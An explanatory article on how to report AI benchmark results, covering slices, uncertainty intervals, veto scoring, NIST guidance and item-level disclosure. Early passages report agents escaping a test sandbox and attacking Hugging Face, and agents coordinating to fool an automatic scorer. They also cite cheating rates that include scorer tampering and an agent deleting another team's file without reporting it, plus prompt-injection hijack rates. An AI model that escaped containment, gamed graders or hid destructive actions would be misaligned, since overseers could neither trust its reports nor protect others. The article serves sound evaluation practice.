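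Real models can fail on a single slice like this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capabilities from earlier models and no distinct jump. But an early variant, tested without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that benchmark. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the failure was in one of several layers of protection. An average over all of SecureBio's benchmarks and variants could easily have hidden the failure.

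A reasonable objection to reporting results separately is that risks can compound. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A tendency to cheat is much more dangerous in a model that can break into other systems, so anyone assessing a model needs to read its cheating and hacking results together. Averaging them would make this harder, because a low score on one would offset a high score on the other.

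### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and reports each one separately. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the main score is the mean cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, that rate ranges from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

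The scenario results could change how we interpret the average cheating rates of some models but not others. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates average 62.8% over 25 scenarios, so they add up to 1,570 percentage points. No scenario can contribute more than 100, so the model cheated in at least 16 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates add up to only about 20 points, so it can't have cheated in much more than 20% of the runs of any scenario.

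The average is least informative for models in between. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both average 4.1%, a total of about 102 percentage points across the scenarios. Either model could have cheated a little in many scenarios, or on every run of one scenario and almost never elsewhere. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that scenario would face a cheating rate close to 100%. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so a buyer can check the environments closest to its own work.

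The order of the better models is also uncertain. Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 8.0%, which is 3.9 points higher than Opus 5.5's. If the two models have similar standard errors, this gap is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, although a paired comparison by scenario might give a clearer answer. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

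The developers rank differently on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, gives the chance that an agent is hijacked when it faces 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has the highest, at 94.3%. But the Gemini 4 models cheat in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well above the rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

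Even someone who wanted a single safety score would have difficulty combining the two results. Gray Swan's figures for chemical misuse are the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt, so they aren't comparable with a rate for 15 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical figure is 1.4%, which would become 19% over 15 attempts if the attempts were independent. Independence is a strong assumption, but with or without it, an average of a one-attempt rate and a 15-attempt rate would have no clear meaning.

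### Rules that don't let strengths offset failures

An evaluator who wants a single score can choose a rule that limits how much good results offset bad ones. The simplest such rule is to report the lowest slice score. Under this rule, Model B scores higher than Model A, 66% to 60%.

The lowest slice score is a sensible summary only if a given percentage is about equally serious in every slice. It is also biased downward when there are many small slices. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of ten slices, and each slice score has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 62%, and it would be lower still with more slices.

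An *all-pass* rule gives credit for a task only if the model meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis uses this rule for GDP.pdf, a test of work with long documents that has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model that met 95% of the criteria, with failures spread at random, would pass about 51% of the tasks (0.95¹³). The rule suits work in which any mistake means someone has to check and repair the whole document. But a minor omission fails a task just as a ruinous error does.

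A *veto* is more selective because only certain failures reduce the score to zero. FrontierCode 2.0 gives a code change zero if it fails any blocking check. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero for a material hallucination (a made-up claim serious enough to matter).

AutomationBench-AA shows how a veto works in detail. Agents carry out tasks across simulated business applications, and programs check the final state of those applications. Some checks are objectives, which the agent has to make true. Others are guardrails, which are true at the start and which the agent must not break. The score for a task is

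$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent breaks any guardrail,} \\ \dfrac{\text{objectives completed}}{\text{all objectives}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a task had four objectives and six guardrails and all ten checks counted equally, an agent that did nothing would get 60%, because every guardrail would still be intact. An agent that completed all four objectives but sent a confidential file to the wrong customer might break one guardrail and get 90%. Both agents get zero under the actual rule.

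That also means a reckless agent and a useless one can get the same score. An average of 50% could come from an agent that safely completes half the objectives in every task, or from one that completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in half the tasks. The evaluator should therefore publish the share of tasks in which the agent broke a guardrail, beside the score.

Scoring a task as zero for a guardrail violation also has little effect on a broad total. If an agent breaks a guardrail in one task out of ten and completes the rest perfectly, it still scores 90% on AutomationBench-AA. The test makes up 5% of the Artificial Analysis index, so these violations lower the model's index score by half a point. A company that considers them unacceptable needs a separate limit on the violation rate.

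Limits like this have to allow for chance. Suppose a company requires a model to refuse at least 85 of the 100 misuse requests. A model with a true refusal rate of 90% would fail about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would pass about 13% of the time. The company could instead require the whole confidence interval to be above 85%. Model B's Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, so B would not pass. If B kept refusing 90% of requests, it would pass with a total of about 200 requests.

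### How much a small slice can show

The main statistical argument against detailed reporting is that small slices give noisy scores. A score near 60% on a slice of 20 items has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Evaluators usually respond by collecting more items for the slices that matter, but this can be expensive for rare and serious failures.

A perfect result on a small slice is particularly easy to misread. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

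$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The *rule of three* implies that a model with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate close to 3%. If a million people made such requests, a 3% failure rate would mean 30,000 harmful replies. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each risk.

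Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent trials. If a model always treats a given request the same way, a perfect record over five attempts at each of 20 requests is compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. Attackers also choose the requests most likely to work, so even a large random sample can understate the danger.

#### Borrowing strength from other slices

*Partial pooling* improves noisy slice scores by moving them towards the average of similar slices. If slice $k$ has score $\bar{x}_k$ and standard error $\text{SE}_k$, the average over slices is $\bar{x}$, and true slice scores have standard deviation $\tau$ around that average, the estimate is

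$$\hat{\theta}_k = \bar{x} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_k^2}\,(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x}).$$

Suppose a model averages 70% across many languages, true scores vary by about 8 points, and the model scores 50% in one language. If that language has 20 questions, the standard error is about 10 points and the formula gives an estimate of 62%. If it has 400 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points and the estimate is 51.5%. The formula moves the 20-question score closer to the average because more of its drop is likely to be chance. NIST's mixed model, described earlier, treats individual questions in a similar way.

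Partial pooling works well when slices are of the same kind and there is no reason to expect any of them to be unusual. It can be dangerous for risks, because the unusual slice is often the one that matters. Suppose a model refuses about 95% of requests in most risk areas but only 1 of the 20 requests tested in another. With the same 8-point spread, the formula would raise the estimated refusal rate in that area from 5% to about 29%. Evaluators should publish the raw count next to any pooled estimate and should not pool refusals with coding or science scores.

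### Many slices and false alarms

With enough slices, some differences will look important by chance. If two models are equally good on 20 independent slices, and the evaluator tests each slice at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 64%. Holm's method, which corrects for testing many pairs of models, can also correct for testing many slices.

Selective quoting is harder to prevent. Suppose each of the 20 slices has 50 items, both models score about 70%, and the correlation between their marks is 0.5. The standard error of the difference on each slice is then 6.5 points. Each developer could expect to find a slice where its own model led by about 12 points, and could advertise that lead without misreporting anything.

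The best protection is to choose the main slices and publish the list before seeing any scores. The evaluator can explore other slices afterwards, but should label those results as exploratory and test any surprising ones on new items.

Slices can also overlap. Artificial Analysis divides AutomationBench-AA's tasks by business domain and by application. Each task belongs to one domain but can involve several applications, so the same failed task may lower the scores for email, spreadsheets and customer records. A reader might mistake those three low scores for three separate weaknesses in the agent.

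Correcting for many slices reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. That is often worthwhile for a claim that one model is better at chemistry, but usually not for a dangerous capability, where missing a real failure is much worse than running an extra test. An evaluator could use uncorrected results to decide which risks to test again, and apply a stricter standard to public claims. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was worth acting on quickly. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI provided updated configurations a week later, before the model's release on November 17.

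### When readers need one number

Someone choosing a model still needs a way to rank the options. The evaluator or buyer can first set a minimum standard for each risk and remove the models that miss it, then rank the rest by a single score based on the capabilities that matter for the job. Setting the minimums still requires judgement, but people can debate a minimum refusal rate of 80% more easily than whether one refusal is worth one working program.

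A buyer choosing a model for a public chatbot might require it to refuse at least 80% of cyber-misuse requests. Model B's whole interval is above that threshold and Model A's interval, from 50.2% to 69.1%, is below it, so the buyer would rule out A despite its better coding score.

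## What evaluation reports disclose

The buyer could rule out Model A only because the evaluator had published the number of refusals as well as the total. Several organisations now ask evaluators for this kind of detail, but many published evaluations leave it out.

### What the guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST covers statistical models in a separate document, AI 800-3.

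Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. The draft lists run variance and question variance as sources of uncertainty, and says that prompt format and the task environment can cause further variation that the analysis may not count. It is weaker on item-level results, which evaluators need only "consider" reporting beside the aggregate. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

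The comment period closed on March 31. In early December, NIST's list of updates still included no final version, only a newer draft guide to a different kind of evaluation.

NIST didn't plan to publish the comments on its draft, but some organisations released their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes, the severity of failures and how results vary between runs on each task.

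Only repeated runs can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task, which is enough to compare agents across many tasks but not to certify that an agent is reliable on any one task. An agent with a 10% chance of failing a task would still pass all five runs 59% of the time.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups asked for results broken down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a test of whether models steer homebuyers by race. Staff who read the raw data found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers, regulators and credentialing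 bodies increasingly use evaluation results, so many readers won't have technical training.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These terms don't specify a number of runs or a type of interval, but an outsider would struggle to reproduce a score without knowing the prompts, the settings and how many attempts the evaluator made. According to the network's own guide, evaluators who adjust their procedure between runs should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

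*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. One criterion covers both uncertainty measures and the number of runs. Others cover the number of items, the exact model version and results under alternative test conditions. The criteria include one example item with a response but not a full set of item-level results, so a report could meet every criterion without giving readers enough data for a paired comparison.

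### What evaluators publish

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper that only printed standard errors would count towards this figure, so the share that ran statistical tests could be lower, although 16.0% is sometimes quoted as that share.

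The review also shows that the assumptions behind many intervals are weak. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks used random sampling alone to choose their items, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

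Practice may have improved since 2024, but Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, still lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits frequently find in agent benchmarks. The uncertainty intervals that evaluators publish usually omit some sources of variation. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variation due to prompts or temperature. In two of Messing's applications, the ordinary standard error was 53–70% smaller than one that also accounted for choices such as the prompt and the grader, so a correct interval would have been two to three times as wide.

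Reports from AI developers are uneven too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or a full account of how the developer had tried to get the best performance from the model.

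All three developers used versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. Each developer could have noticeably improved its report by copying a competitor's practice.

The same test shows why reports should describe their method even when they give an interval. In OpenAI's easier format, where the model picks a single answer, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators required the model to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Even a perfectly calculated interval around 59% would not have shown readers that the easier format might have missed an improvement.

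Reed and colleagues deliberately chose developers that disclosed more than most, so the typical report at the time probably disclosed less. But all three reports came out before STREAM, and later reports may disclose more because of it.

### Error bars without labels

Suppose a chart shows Model A's score as 72.0% with an error bar from 70.6% to 73.4%. The error bar extends one standard error on either side of the score, but the chart doesn't say so. A reader who mistakes the error bar for a 95% confidence interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

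Mistaking a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval can change a decision. If a company requires 70% accuracy, Model A appears to pass comfortably because its whole error bar is above 70%, but the actual 95% interval starts at 69.2%. Bars of one standard error miss the true value about 32% of the time, compared with 5% for 95% intervals.

Arawjo found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that unlabelled error bars are common. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, prints a plus-or-minus figure and, on its full leaderboard, labels it only a "range". Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals, but the bars were so faint that they were easy to miss.

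Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". This describes the calculation but doesn't say whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. "Within problems" also suggests that Anthropic resampled repeated attempts at each problem, in which case the bars would cover run variance but not question variance. A complete label has to give both the type of bar and the variation it covers:

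| What the bar shows | Length for Model A, one run |
|---|---|
| One standard error, runs only | ±0.8 points |
| 95% interval, runs only | ±1.5 points |
| One standard error, questions and runs | ±1.4 points |
| 95% interval, questions and runs | ±2.8 points |

The two middle bars would look nearly identical on a chart. A reader who knew only that a bar was about 1.5 points long couldn't tell whether to double it or what the doubled bar would mean.

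Arawjo proposes a chart in which the 95% interval is solid and the colour fades towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. In earlier experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from similar charts than from ordinary error bars. A fading bar still needs a label to show whether the interval covers other prompts or other questions.

### Releasing item-level results

Readers with item-level results can apply their own weights, group related questions, define new slices and make paired comparisons. From the slice counts alone, the standard error of A's lead could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.4 points, whereas the item-level results give 1.4.

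An evaluator can publish the marks without the questions. Each row of the file needs only an arbitrary item code, the item's slice, any cluster it belongs to, such as a shared passage, the run number, the mark and the reason for any missing output. One run of both models produces 2,000 short rows, so publishing them takes very little effort.

Outsiders can't check the grading from a file of scores alone, however. They would need the answer key and the model's replies to find errors like the one on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected a correctly rounded number. Transcripts can reveal more. The Princeton University researchers used a model to check agents' transcripts against rules for customer-service work, and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. Final accuracy scores would not have shown this. But transcripts of long agent runs are large, and whoever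 releases them may first have to remove private or dangerous material.

The main argument against publishing the questions is that developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not (contamination). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding part of each dataset and comparing models' scores on the public and private parts. It adds that the private part may have to be large, since developers can generate new training data from the public part.

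Comparing a model's scores on public and private items detects only fairly serious contamination. Suppose the evaluator of the fictional benchmark publishes a random 700 items and keeps 300 private. For a model that scores about 72%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 3.1 points. Training on the public items would have to raise the public score by about six points before the gap became significant, and an even split would lower that threshold only slightly. The private score is the safer headline figure, even though its standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 1.4 for all 1,000 items.

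Evaluators can also keep the whole test private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme in which NIST tests submitted models on blind data, starting with a small number of datasets. Readers then have to trust the organisation that holds the questions. Item-level marks can still reveal answers, because a developer who submits repeatedly can change one answer at a time and see which marks change. Limiting submissions or delaying the release of the marks reduces this risk.

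Hazardous content needs stricter limits. Publishing the 40 misuse requests that Model A failed to refuse would give attackers a list of prompts that work. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposes sorting biological-safety results by whether they should be public, shared with trusted experts or kept private. ISED suggests publishing a description of how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, possibly with synthetic examples. Under STREAM, a developer can show withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

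None of these arguments justifies withholding anonymous item-level marks for a released model. Evaluators should probably publish those marks by default and decide separately whether to publish the questions, replies and transcripts.

### A short report on Models A and B

The following report uses the fictional results from earlier sections. It assumes that Model B's 40 missing outputs were timeouts under a published limit. The evaluator chose the first prompt and the first run for the main results before seeing any scores. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals that account for the choice of questions and random variation between runs.

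| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Missing outputs, marked wrong | 0 | 40, all coding |
| Coding (600 items) | 480 correct, 80.0% (76.6–83.0) | 420 correct, 70.0% (66.2–73.5) |
| Science (300 items) | 180 correct, 60.0% (54.4–65.4) | 198 correct, 66.0% (60.5–71.1) |
| Cyber-misuse requests (100 items) | 60 refused, 60.0% (50.2–69.1) | 90 refused, 90.0% (82.6–94.5) |
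| Total, items counted equally | 720 correct, 72.0% (69.1–74.7) | 708 correct, 70.8% (67.9–73.5) |
| Total, slices counted equally | 66.7% (62.8–70.5) | 75.3% (72.4–78.3) |
| Possible item-weighted total had every output arrived | 72.0% | 70.8% to 74.8% |

The evaluator also ran Model A a second time under the first prompt, and ran both models once under each of four other prompts.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | Variation covered |
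|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead, items counted equally | 1.2 points | −1.6 to 4.0 | Questions and runs, paired by item |
| B's lead, slices counted equally | 8.7 points | 3.8 to 13.5 | Questions and runs, unpaired |
| A on these 1,000 items, two runs | 72.0% | 70.9 to 73.1 | Runs only |
| A's average over five prompts | 71.0% | 66.0 to 76.0 | Prompts and runs, same items |
| B's average over five prompts | 71.2% | 70.3 to 72.1 | Prompts and runs, same items |

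The intervals in the first table leave out the uncertainty from changing the prompt, which for Model A's score is larger than the uncertainty from changing the questions. No interval in either table accounts for a different grader or harness, or for users whose requests are unlike the benchmark's items. The evaluator publishes the item-level marks with the report, but shares the text of the misuse requests and the replies to them only with the two developers.
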